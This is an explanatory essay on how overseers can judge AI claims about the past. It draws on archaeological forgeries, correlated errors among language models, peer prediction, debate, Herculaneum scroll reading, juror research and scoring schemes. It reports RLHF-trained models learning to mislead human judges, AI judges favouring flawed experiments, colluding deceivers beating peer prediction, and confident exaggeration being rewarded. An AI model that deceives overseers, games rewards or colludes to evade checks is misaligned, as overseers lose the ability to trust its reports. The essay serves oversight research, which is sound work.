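### Forgeries that experts hoped to find

Archaeology has had liars too, and colleagues mostly failed to catch them by judging their character. In 1912 Charles Dawson, an English solicitor and collector, and Arthur Smith Woodward of the British Museum announced that they had found the remains of an early human in gravel at Piltdown in Sussex. It had a large, humanlike skull and an apelike jaw. Many British scientists were looking for such an ancestor because they expected a large brain to have evolved early.

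Somebody, almost certainly Dawson, had combined pieces of a human skull with an orangutan's jaw, stained the bones and filed down the teeth. The part of the jaw that would have shown the mismatch was missing. Some researchers argued from the start that the pieces came from two different animals. Reports of similar fragments from a second site won over several doubters, since a human skull and an ape's jaw were unlikely to end up together by chance twice. But the two finds were not independent. Later DNA work suggested that teeth from both came from the same orangutan.

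Chemical tests exposed the fraud. Buried bones absorb fluorine from groundwater, so bones that have lain together for the same time should contain similar amounts. Tests in 1949 showed that the remains were much too young, and better tests in 1953 showed that the skull and jaw didn't belong together. A microscope also revealed scratches from a file on the teeth.

From the 1980s, the Japanese amateur archaeologist Shinichi Fujimura kept reporting stone tools from older and older layers, which eventually seemed to put people in Japan more than 500,000 years ago. His colleagues hoped for such finds and had often predicted where they would turn up. Two archaeologists, Shizuo Oda and Charles Keally, published serious doubts in 1986, with little effect. In 2000 the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* secretly filmed Fujimura burying tools before a dig. Investigators later found signs of fraud at well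 over a hundred sites. Some of the tools had marks from iron farm equipment, which must have struck them in modern fields.

Fujimura's false claim was that the tools came from the layers, so the dating of the layers themselves could be correct. Both forgers supplied what experts expected, so the fact that the finds matched expectations was poor evidence that they were real. Training on human approval could likewise lead an AI to supply what people expect, without any intention to deceive. The overseer can respond as the investigators did, by testing a property that a forger would not have thought to fake, or by watching how the evidence is produced. For an AI, that means opening the original data and keeping independent logs of its searches and calculations.

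### Sincere and wrong

Smith Woodward seems to have been sincere. He kept digging near Piltdown for years after Dawson's death in 1916, found nothing important, and defended the fossil in a book published after his own death. He would have given the same answer in private as in public, and he would have passed a perfect lie detector test.

An AI that passes every test in this section could be in the same position. Suppose that its beliefs about yes-or-no questions are right 70% of the time, and that it states the opposite of its belief in 20% of cases, whether or not the belief is right. The share of its statements that are true is:

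0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

Removing every lie would raise the share of true statements from the AI to 70%. The other 30% would be honest mistakes, which more honesty tests would not find.

Passing these checks makes the overseer's other evidence easier to use. If an AI reports its real confidence on both known-answer and uncheckable cases, its record on the known-answer cases is a better guide to the uncheckable ones, though its judgment may still be worse on harder questions. A sincere AI should also disclose the contrary evidence it knows about when asked. But it can't disclose an error it hasn't noticed in the scholarship it learned from, or correct a false belief that its training rewarded. To find those, the overseer has to go back to the traces and the assumptions behind the claim.

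## Interpreting agreement among AI systems

An AI can be sincere and wrong, so an overseer may want a second opinion from another AI. If five models all give drought as the reason the river town emptied, their agreement supports that answer only to the extent that they would have been unlikely to agree if drought were not the cause. Agreement adds little when one mistake could produce every answer, as with lines of evidence that share an assumption.

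### Asking one model many times

Suppose the overseer allows for chance variation by asking one model about the town in 20 separate sessions, and it gives drought as the cause in 18. The model's rate of giving that answer is about 90%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. Asking 2,000 times would cut the standard error to less than one point. But the extra sessions would measure the model's habits more precisely without providing any new information about the town.

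The rate is still useful as a measure of the model's uncertainty. The overseer can test it on questions with known answers, like any other statement of confidence, to see how often an answer that the model repeats 90% of the time is right. Repeating a question may also expose some inventions, because a model that makes up the number of an excavation report may well give a different number next time. But a misconception common in the model's training texts is more likely to come back every time.

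*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found such stable errors in a small test of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it. Their average consistency on these questions was 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4.1 and 0.70 to 0.87 for the Claude models, out of a maximum of 1. With so few questions, some of the evidence that the models shared errors more often than chance was not statistically significant, but larger studies provide stronger evidence.

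### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used two large sets of questions. In the first, answered by 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. In the second, answered by 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

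Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but models from different companies also shared errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. An overseer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

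The 60% figure describes only part of the problem, because models can also tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. The chance that an answer they agree on is right depends on how their errors are related:

Unrelated errors: 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09 × 1/3) = 94%  
Same wrong option 60% of the time: 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09 × 0.6) = 90%  
The same, and both fail on 20% of questions: 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20 × 0.6) = 83%

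In the first two lines, both models fail on 9% of questions, as expected if their failures were unrelated. In the third, they fail together about twice as often. Agreement then raises the probability from 70% to 83%, roughly half the increase that unrelated errors would give.

Adding more models may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The study attributes this gap to correlated errors, but giving weak models the same vote as strong ones could also explain it. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, which is weak evidence for the study's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing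 at random would include a right answer about 98.7% of the time.

Some wrong options attract almost all models, so comparing two models' agreement with the level expected from random guessing can exaggerate how alike they are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten tests. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly the wrong options attract models in general. They then scored the pair's agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected from this estimate and 1 is the maximum.

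They also measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. The average score for shared errors fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among those with the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. An overseer could use this measure to choose a more varied group of models, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected. The correction also removes mistakes that all models are prone to, which can mislead an overseer just as badly.

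Shared errors also affect AI judges and critics. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to mark other models' answers. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own mistakes. They underrated stronger models because they could not recognize right answers that they had missed themselves. A critic's approval of a report about the past is therefore weak evidence if the critic learned from the same literature as the report's author. A specific objection is more useful because the overseer can check it without trusting the critic.

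### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction is a more elaborate way to use several models when nobody has the correct answers. Economists developed it to encourage honest answers from people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. It works as follows:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question separately.
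2. One participant becomes the source, whose answer will receive a score, and another becomes the target.
3. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's exact answer without seeing the source's answer.
4. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
5. The source scores the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

Score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

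The procedure repeats these steps with each participant as source and as target, and adds up each source's scores. The expert doesn't need to be told which answer is right. The procedure first shows it a few earlier questions with both participants' answers, which give some indication of how each one writes.

Suppose the target says that the river moved away from the town, and the expert initially gives this answer a 20% probability. Source A describes a dry channel beside the town, which raises the probability to 50%. Source B invents a plague, which lowers it to 10%. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

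Source A: ln(0.50) − ln(0.20) = 0.92  
Source B: ln(0.10) − ln(0.20) = −0.69

This differs from a majority vote because an answer scores almost nothing for repeating what the expert already expected. Raising a probability from 95% to 97% scores only 0.02. An answer can also score well by helping the expert predict a different answer that contradicts it. For example, one model's solution to a tricky problem may show the expert where other models are likely to go wrong.

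Qiu and colleagues prove that no participant can raise its expected score by answering dishonestly if all the others answer honestly and all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second proof allows these beliefs to differ, as long as there are many participants and experts drawn from the same varied population.

#### Results with small experts

The experiments used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. In the main training test, the researchers first made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over low-scoring ones, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert that supplied the scores had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model in training. Rewards from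 an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The researchers also tested whether the scores could separate honest participants from ones told to give false but convincing answers. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the source because it can't work out the answer alone, so a misleading source damages its predictions more visibly.

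The same dependence can make a strong expert a poor choice. In one comparison with participants of up to 8 billion parameters, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with whether individual answers were correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. With an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.24. An overseer would have to test several experts on cases with known answers before relying on any of them.

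#### Where the guarantee stops

The proofs cover one participant deceiving while the others stay honest, but they don't cover collusion. In an experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when there was one deceiver, but deceivers scored higher once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, and results were mixed with three deceivers. The formula itself allows models to coordinate on falsehood. If every model reversed its yes-or-no answers and the expert knew this, the answers would predict each other as well as before.

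Models that share a misconception can get high scores without deceiving anyone. Suppose most participants learned from old textbooks that Neanderthal men did the hunting, and the expert assigns a 60% probability that the target will say so. A source that repeats the claim might raise this to 90%, for a score of 0.41, while a source that describes the mixed evidence from teeth might lower it to 50%, for a score of −0.18. This is consistent with the proofs, because honesty in them means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true.

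Qiu and colleagues' results also vary by subject. Across models and topics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. These figures give little reason to use peer prediction on claims about Neanderthals or abandoned towns until someone has tested it on similar questions with known answers.

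### What a debate leaves to its judge

In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. Each side tries to win, so it has a reason to point out what the other left out. A critic that only has to approve or reject a report may lack that reason. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debates with more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. They needed questions with known answers to measure this, so their result does not establish how well debate works when the answers are unknown.

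Debate can reduce a large question to a small one that the judge can check. Suppose one AI argues that narrow tree rings prove a drought at the river town, and the other replies that the trees grew 200 kilometers away. The judge can look up where they grew without knowing much archaeology. If the second AI instead argues that hillside trees are a poor guide to the town's harvests, the judge has to evaluate a background assumption and may need a specialist.

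The judge must also decide whether the disputed point matters to the conclusion. A debater can win an argument about one tree even though most of the evidence for drought is unaffected. If the surviving traces favor neither side, the judge should rule the question undecided, and the rules should allow that verdict. If they don't, the judge has to pick a winner and may choose the better speaker.

When a debater admits a fact that hurts its case, the admission is stronger evidence than ordinary agreement, because the debater had a reason to deny it. But if both debaters learned the same mistake, neither will challenge it, and the judge may treat it as an agreed fact.

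### Reading the sealed scrolls from Herculaneum

Agreement between AI systems has been important evidence in reading the Herculaneum scrolls. The eruption of Vesuvius that buried Pompeii also carbonized this ancient library, and the scrolls crumble when people try to open them. Researchers can scan a sealed scroll with X-rays, trace the papyrus layers in the scan and flatten them on a computer. But the ink is hard to see in the scans because it is mostly carbon, like the burnt papyrus, so people trained AI models to find it. A model that had learned what Greek looks like might invent letters, and nobody could open the scroll to check.

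The Vesuvius Challenge, launched in March 2023, offered prizes for finding readable text in unopened Herculaneum scrolls. Luke Farritor, a student, found the first word, *porphyras* (purple), by training a model on a cracked texture that another contestant had noticed on the papyrus. Youssef Nader then found the same word by a different method that started from broken fragments with visible ink. Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) calls the second discovery independent, but says that Nader had seen Farritor's early results and chose the same area because of them. Nader's result was good evidence that the letters did not depend on Farritor's method, though Nader may have known what to look for.

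#### Guards against invented letters

For the contest's main prize, separate teams submitted images of the same area in another part of the scroll. Vesuvius Challenge (2024) reports that different models, trained on different labels, produced extremely similar results. The reviewers ran the winning code themselves to make sure nobody had stored a picture of the text inside a model.

The models also processed only tiny areas at a time, about 0.6 millimeters wide in later work. They marked spots of ink without being trained to recognize letters or words, and writing appeared only when a program put the spots together. A model with so little context can mistake a crack for ink, but its mistakes are very unlikely to form Greek sentences, and two such models are even less likely to produce the same false sentence.

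Specialists in ancient papyri then independently read anonymized entries. In the earlier contest, they had also stated their confidence in each letter. Their reading was a useful check because the models contained no information about Greek. If faults in the models had produced the marks, the specialists would probably have found few real words.

The teams did share some possible sources of error. They used the same scan, and the organizers had traced and flattened the papyrus for them. Tracing can jump from one layer to the next, so every team could have read the same false join between two lines. Their agreement was therefore better evidence for individual letters than for the order of the text. Some contestants also repeatedly trained models on the models' own earlier output, which can reinforce mistakes.

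#### A better scan and newer readings

A new scan of the same scroll has since provided a more direct check. It recorded details of 2.4 micrometers, compared with 7.9 in the 2023 data (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, 2026). The ink is visible as bright deposits on the papyrus, and these confirm the 2023 reading. Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026) describes the match as one-to-one. This is stronger evidence than agreement from another model, because people can see the deposits in the scan themselves.

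The same study reports the first complete reading of the surviving part of a rolled Herculaneum scroll, known as PHerc. 1667. It contains the lower parts of 22 columns of a work on ethics, probably Stoic. Nine specialists worked on the text and accepted a reading only if it met three conditions:

- The digital surface closely followed the papyrus.
- The letters looked the same when the researchers repeated the processing.
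- The specialists endorsed the reading independently or resolved their differences by consensus.

The researchers marked uncertain letters and left about 33 of roughly 860 square centimeters undeciphered. In a third scroll, they found a title identifying it as Book 8 of *On Gods* by the philosopher Philodemus.

In a case from November 2026, agreement among several teams confirmed the clear letters in another scroll, but specialists needed a clearer image to read the faint ones. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) reports that the teams had found the same eight Greek letters. For almost a month, the specialists disagreed about whether the next letter was mu or nu. A slightly clearer image from Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill then showed one more stroke, and the specialists agreed that the marks were two letters, alpha and iota.

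Language models that answer questions about the past lack the scroll readers' main safeguard, because they can usually predict the answer people expect. An overseer could partly imitate the small windows by giving each model a separate piece of evidence and hiding the hypothesis. One model might date the tree rings and another the last repairs to the houses, with neither told about the drought. Agreement between those dates would be stronger evidence than two essays that name drought as the cause, though the models could still recognize a famous site and infer the hypothesis.

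### A rule for weighing agreement

The overseer should at first count all the agreeing AI answers as one, and give them extra weight only for a demonstrated reason. Results on questions with known answers can provide such a reason. Suppose three models are each right on 70% of 200 such questions. They all agree on 150 and are right on 120 of those, or 80%. On similar questions, their agreement then supports a probability of about 80% that their shared answer is right. If their errors were unrelated and each question had four options, the probability would be 99%.

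The test cases should include popular misconceptions and questions with little evidence, because models are most likely to be wrong together on these. To test an AI critic, the overseer can plant errors in similar reports and count how many the critic finds. Repeated answers from one model count as one answer, and how often the model repeats an answer measures only its confidence.

The other good reason to give agreement more weight is that the systems used different evidence and methods and did not know what answer to expect. Even then, the overseer should list what the systems shared, such as the traced papyrus in the scroll contest, and give no extra weight to any part of the conclusion that a fault in those shared elements could have produced.

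Disagreement doesn't need the same allowance, because if two models give answers that can't both be true, at least one is wrong. The overseer should then find out which trace or assumption accounts for the difference.

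## Setting rewards so that confident storytelling does not pay

Training an AI on an overseer's judgments teaches it the overseer's preferences, and for questions about the distant past, there is no known correct answer to show when those preferences are wrong. Research on jurors gives some idea of what overseers might prefer, because jurors also have to reconstruct an event they did not see from incomplete evidence, and may never learn whether they were right.

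### Why jurors believe a story

In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) tested whether the order of the evidence can change a verdict. They played a recorded summary of a real murder trial to 130 college students acting as jurors. Every student heard the same 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defense. Each side's statements came in either "story order", the order in which the events happened, or "witness order", the order in which witnesses had given them at the trial. The table shows how many students chose a guilty verdict.

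| | Defense in story order | Defense in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The guilty rate was 78% when only the prosecution told a story and 31% when only the defense did. When both sides used the same order, the advantages nearly canceled out. But students who heard two orderly stories were more confident in their verdicts than the other students. The researchers had not predicted this, and one would expect two good stories to make people less sure, since both can't be true. The experiment used only one case, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

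According to *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996), jurors accept a story when it accounts for most of the evidence and is coherent, meaning it has no contradictions or missing parts and fits what they know about the world. They are more confident if no rival story is equally coherent.

Most of these tests are sensible, but requiring a complete account can reward making things up. Our knowledge of the past has gaps, and an account that admits them seems less convincing than one that fills them with motives and events. Each added detail makes the account more persuasive but less likely to be entirely true.

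A detailed story becomes risky when someone looks for mistakes in it. According to Hastie and Pennington, the prosecution in the Simpson trial committed early to a detailed story of the police investigation, and the defense gained by exposing many small inconsistencies. An AI's report on Neanderthals won't get this kind of scrutiny unless the overseer arranges it.

### Confidence pays until someone finds an error

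Jurors tend to believe confident witnesses. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested whether this holds after a witness makes a mistake. In the first experiment, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half of the versions the witness was wrong about when a thief had left the victim's room. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did.

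In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They favored the confident witness at first, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they favored the unsure one. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney likewise concluded from two experiments that people trust witnesses whose confidence matches their accuracy.

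People can therefore penalize overconfidence, but only after they find out about an error. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that people go back to trusting confident advisers when feedback on their accuracy is unavailable or costly. That is the usual situation with claims about the distant past.

A recent case shows that some false claims are easier to expose than others. In the fall of 2026 Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google, announced that his AI agents had found an unreported Maya site in laser scans of Mexican forest. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* that the story spread on social media and in the press before the archaeologist Sarah Parcak pointed out that other researchers had already published the site. Miotti then corrected his post, *My AI Agents (Re)discovered a Maya Site in 72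 Hours*, and explained that the agents had missed a 2025 paper, which was enough to refute the claim that the site was unreported. If the agents had instead offered an explanation of why the site's people left, there might have been no evidence to refute it.

In the second witness experiment, the mistake that changed people's minds had nothing to do with the accident. This suggests that an overseer who can't check an AI's main claim can partly make up for it by looking for confident errors in minor facts, such as the date of an excavation or the distance between two sites. This method does not catch an AI that gets every minor fact right and exaggerates only its conclusion.

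### How training came to reward persuasion

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

| Task and reward | Wrong judgments before | Wrong judgments after |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, reward built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Answering questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
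| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The trained models won more approval without necessarily being right more often. In the first case, people's judgments became less accurate than coin tosses. Models trained with a better reward misled people much less, so the main cause seems to be what the developers rewarded. The researchers could detect the problem only because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, the rise in approval would have looked like an improvement.

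In other work from 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported that people comparing answers for use in training tended to mark down those that expressed uncertainty. Jixuan Leng and colleagues found that same year that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whether or not the answers were good.

Later research showed that developers can correct some of this. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They proposed announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with a probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − 9(1 − *q*), which is above zero only if *q* is more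 than 90%.

Also in 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues combined the usual reward for right answers with a Brier score for the model's stated confidence. Their models became better calibrated and stayed about as accurate. Both remedies need questions with known answers, so they don't directly change the reward a model gets for exaggerating when nobody can check its claims.

### AI judges that mistake detail for rigor

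Developers also use AI models as judges, and these can have similar weaknesses. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognize a flawed experiment. They took descriptions of experiments from leading machine learning papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. In some copies, the measurement did not match the claim, and in others, one method had an unfair advantage.

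The test has 1,858 pairs. A model sees both designs, chooses the sounder one, and then chooses again with the order reversed. It gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The best models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, scored about 78% to 79%. Fable 5's score uses Opus 5's answers for pairs that Fable 5 declined to judge. Counting those pairs as errors lowers its score to 73.5%.

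In their written explanations for choosing the flawed design, models often praised it for being specific, open about its procedure or in line with common practice. One model identified that the flawed design leaked information the experiment should have withheld, but preferred it because it disclosed the leak. Another called the same decision to exclude failed cases a warning sign when the designs were presented in one order and a perfect solution when the order was reversed. The models often identified the relevant problem but gave it too little weight.

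All the models were less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points, when they scored each design separately from 0 to 100 instead of comparing two side by side. Separate scoring is closer to how an overseer would use a judge to reward single reports. The best model, Opus 5, scored the sounder design higher in 68.8% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A developer who trained a model with Opus 5's scores would reward the flawed design more in nearly a third of such pairs.

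Some features of the test make the models look worse than they are. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models had found easy, and they estimate from human reviews that only 86% of the remaining pairs are valid. When reviewers examined pairs that three strong models had all failed, they accepted only 66%, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. On the other hand, a real proposal may have several flaws at once and doesn't come with a sound version for comparison. The test covers only machine learning, but a report on an abandoned town can also get credit it hasn't earned because it is specific and follows the usual format.

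### What a confident error has to cost

A simple calculation shows why occasional checks may not offset a reviewer's preference for confidence. Suppose a reviewer gives a reward of 0.9 to a confident account and 0.6 to a hedged one. The AI thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, and the overseer checks one claim in ten. If a check exposes a confident error, the AI loses *L*. The expected rewards are:

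Confident: 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 × *L* = 0.9 − 0.05*L*  
Hedged: 0.6

Hedging pays only if *L* is more than 6, which is over six times the reward for a confident account. Even then, the AI still gains by stating a 90% likely claim as fact, because its expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.84. In general, the penalty must be greater than:

Difference in reward ÷ (share of claims checked × chance of being wrong)

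| Probability that the claim is true | Every claim checked | One in 10 checked | One in 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 6 | 60 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 15 | 150 |
| 90% | 3 | 30 | 300 |

If nobody can ever check a claim, no penalty is large enough.

Very large penalties can make an AI hedge even when it is almost certain, because checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and catches 95% of false ones. With a penalty of 60 and one claim in ten checked, an AI that is 99% sure of a claim would earn 0.55 on average for stating it confidently and 0.6 for hedging, so it would do better to hedge on almost everything.

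Reducing the reviewer's preference for confident accounts is often the better option. If the reviewer gave 0.65 to the confident account and 0.6 to the hedged one, the penalty needed for the 50% claim would fall from 6 to 1. The overseer would have to check six times as many claims to get the same reduction from checking alone.

### Spot checks and probability scores

Spot checks work best when the AI can't predict which claims the overseer will check. If the overseer checks one claim in ten but always picks from topics with good records, the AI can learn to be careful on those topics and exaggerate elsewhere.

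An overseer who cannot check a conclusion can still spot-check the statements that support it. If two of a report's 20 checkable statements are false, checking five at random has about a 45% chance of finding at least one false statement. This discourages careless or invented evidence, but an AI could still learn to attach an exaggerated conclusion to accurate evidence.

Scoring stated probabilities on known-answer cases targets the exaggeration itself, but it works properly only if nothing else rewards confidence. Suppose the reviewer's reward rises steadily with the probability the AI states, from 0.6 at 50% to 0.9 at 100%. The overseer also checks a share *c* of the claims and deducts *w* times the squared error of the stated probability. If the AI believes that a claim has a probability *q* of being true, its expected reward is highest when it states:

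*q* + 0.3 ÷ (*c* × *w*)

With one claim in ten checked and *w* = 6, the AI gets the most reward by overstating its probability by 50 percentage points, which means presenting a claim it considers 50% likely as certain. Raising *w* to 60 reduces the exaggeration to 5 points. On cases with known answers, the overseer can prevent the exaggeration entirely by leaving the reviewer's opinion out of the reward for the stated probability. But honesty on those cases may not carry over to claims that cannot be checked.

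### Judging the evidence before the prose

An overseer can also reduce the influence of style by examining the evidence before reading the story. Ebadian and colleagues tried something similar on 896 of their harder pairs of designs. The judge chose better when given a separate review of each design, with the problems sorted by severity, even though the reviews didn't reveal that one design contained a planted flaw. Telling the judge that one design was flawed also helped, and naming the type of flaw helped more. It may therefore be better to ask an AI judge what is wrong with a report than how good it is.

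The juror experiment suggests presenting every account in the same form, since the advantage of telling a story nearly disappeared when both sides used the same order. The following procedure combines these ideas, but nobody has yet shown that it works for AI claims about the past.

1. A separate system lists the traces, the assumptions and the main rival explanations in a standard format. It should search for contrary evidence too.
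2. The judge uses the list to set a range of reasonable probabilities for the claim, without seeing the report.
3. The judge then reads the report and marks it down if its confidence falls outside that range.

The overseer should still ask the AI for a story, since writing out a sequence of events helped geologists interpret an image of buried rock. The reward should depend on whether each stage is possible and agrees with the evidence, not on how smoothly the story reads.

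It also helps to score the argument and the conclusion separately. When the answer is known, a bad argument can still reach the right conclusion by luck, and a careful argument can reach a wrong one. A single overall score hides this difference, and training on it could reinforce the bad argument. When the answer can't be checked, the overseer can score only the argument and whether the stated confidence fits it. The argument score should rely on points that someone can check, such as whether each source supports the statement attached to it. Otherwise, it may reward persuasiveness.

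### When hedging pays too well

An overseer who rewards caution too much will get empty hedging. If the reviewer gave 0.9 to hedged accounts and 0.6 to confident ones, an AI would score higher by calling even the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous debatable. Hedging can also protect an AI from the consequences of its errors. In the first witness experiment, an unsure witness who made a mistake was about as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none.

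Probability scores also discourage this kind of hedging. An AI that is 95% sure of a claim has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 if it states 95%, and a worse score of 0.25 if it states 50%. The test on biological hypotheses showed underconfidence in current models.

When a claim can't be checked, the overseer has to look at what the hedge contains. "Scholars still debate why people left the town" could apply to almost any ruin. In a more useful hedge, the AI might give drought a 60% chance and a change in the river's course 25%, and add that finding an old channel of the right age beside the town would make the river the more likely cause.

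The overseer can test whether an AI's hedging depends on the evidence by giving one copy of the AI all the evidence and another copy everything except the strongest item. If both state the same probability, either that item matters less than the overseer thought or the AI is hedging out of habit. Repeating the test on cases with known answers would help show which is more likely.

### The OpenAI to Z Challenge

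A contest that OpenAI (2025) ran in archaeology shows how these problems can arise in a real scoring scheme. The OpenAI to Z Challenge offered $400,000 in prizes for using the company's models to find possible archaeological sites in the Amazon, mainly in Brazil. Entrants worked from public satellite images, laser scans and historical texts. Each entry had to cite at least two public sources that anyone could open, and then competed for up to 20 points on each of five criteria:

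- **Evidence depth:** the quality and range of the data
- **Clarity:** clear maps and measurements, and "how convincingly they converge on the point"
- **Reproducibility:** whether others could easily repeat the work
- **Novelty:** whether the entry found something new or clever
- **Presentation craft:** smooth visuals, good pacing and the ability to handle questions live

The reproducibility criterion and the demand for open sources gave entrants a reason to make their work checkable. But entrants earned no points if a site turned out to be real, or for saying how likely that was. OpenAI acknowledged that the challenge might not have a right or wrong answer, yet its announcement invited entrants to gather "irrefutable evidence".

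Adding the five scores together also let presentation make up for weak evidence. An entry with 8 points for evidence and 20 on each of the other four criteria would get 88, beating an entry with 20 for evidence and 16 on each of the others, which would get 84. A minimum score for evidence would have prevented this.

The winning team identified 67 patches, each about a square mile, that might contain ancient sites. The judges included Sarah Parcak, who works on Egypt, and Chris Fisher, who works on Mesoamerica. Ravindranath (2025) reports in *Where should archaeologists dig next?* that they praised the team for combining data creatively and said its method was easy to replicate. Parcak thought the team's write-up was nearly good enough to submit to an archaeology journal. These are good reasons to investigate the patches, but they don't establish that any patch contains a site. The team had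 no plans to visit the patches.

One of the winners, Yao Zhao, said the results made sense because many of the patches were near water, where ancient societies tended to settle. That makes the predictions plausible, but it also means a much simpler method might do nearly as well. If surveys found sites in 25% of the predicted patches and 20% of random patches along the same rivers, the AI would have been only slightly better than picking places near rivers at random.

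The Brazilian archaeology society, SAB (2025), had objected to the contest soon after its launch. It criticized the lack of specific criteria for choosing finalists and the absence of Amazon specialists from the jury. It also objected to the plan to broadcast "convincing" findings that no specialist had verified, when false stories about lost cities in the Amazon were already common. Regattieri (2025), in *Unpacking OpenAI's Amazonian Archaeology Initiative*, complained that the contest replaced professional procedures with leaderboard metrics.

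Better scoring would not address the criticisms about consent and the law. SAB saw no sign that OpenAI had consulted Indigenous communities or obtained the agreement of Brazil's heritage agency, IPHAN, for the fieldwork offered to the contest winners. OpenAI told National Geographic that it was following local laws and that entrants used only data that was already public. In July 2026, Bonin's *MPF decide investigada dona do ChatGPT por 'caça ao tesouro' na Amazônia* reported that Brazilian federal prosecutors had decided to investigate the company over the contest.

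A better scheme would have asked each team for the probability that each patch contained a site. With permission from the communities concerned, the organizers could have mixed in areas where archaeologists had recently confirmed or ruled out sites but not yet published the results, and scored the teams' probabilities on those areas. They could also have withheld part of the prize until archaeologists surveyed a random sample of the predicted patches and some ordinary riverside patches for comparison. Those surveys would need IPHAN's approval and local consent, so archaeologists might never survey some patches. For unsurveyed patches, the organizers could reward the evidence and the team's record on known cases, without paying more for a confident story.

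## Worked example of an AI that redated Athenian decrees

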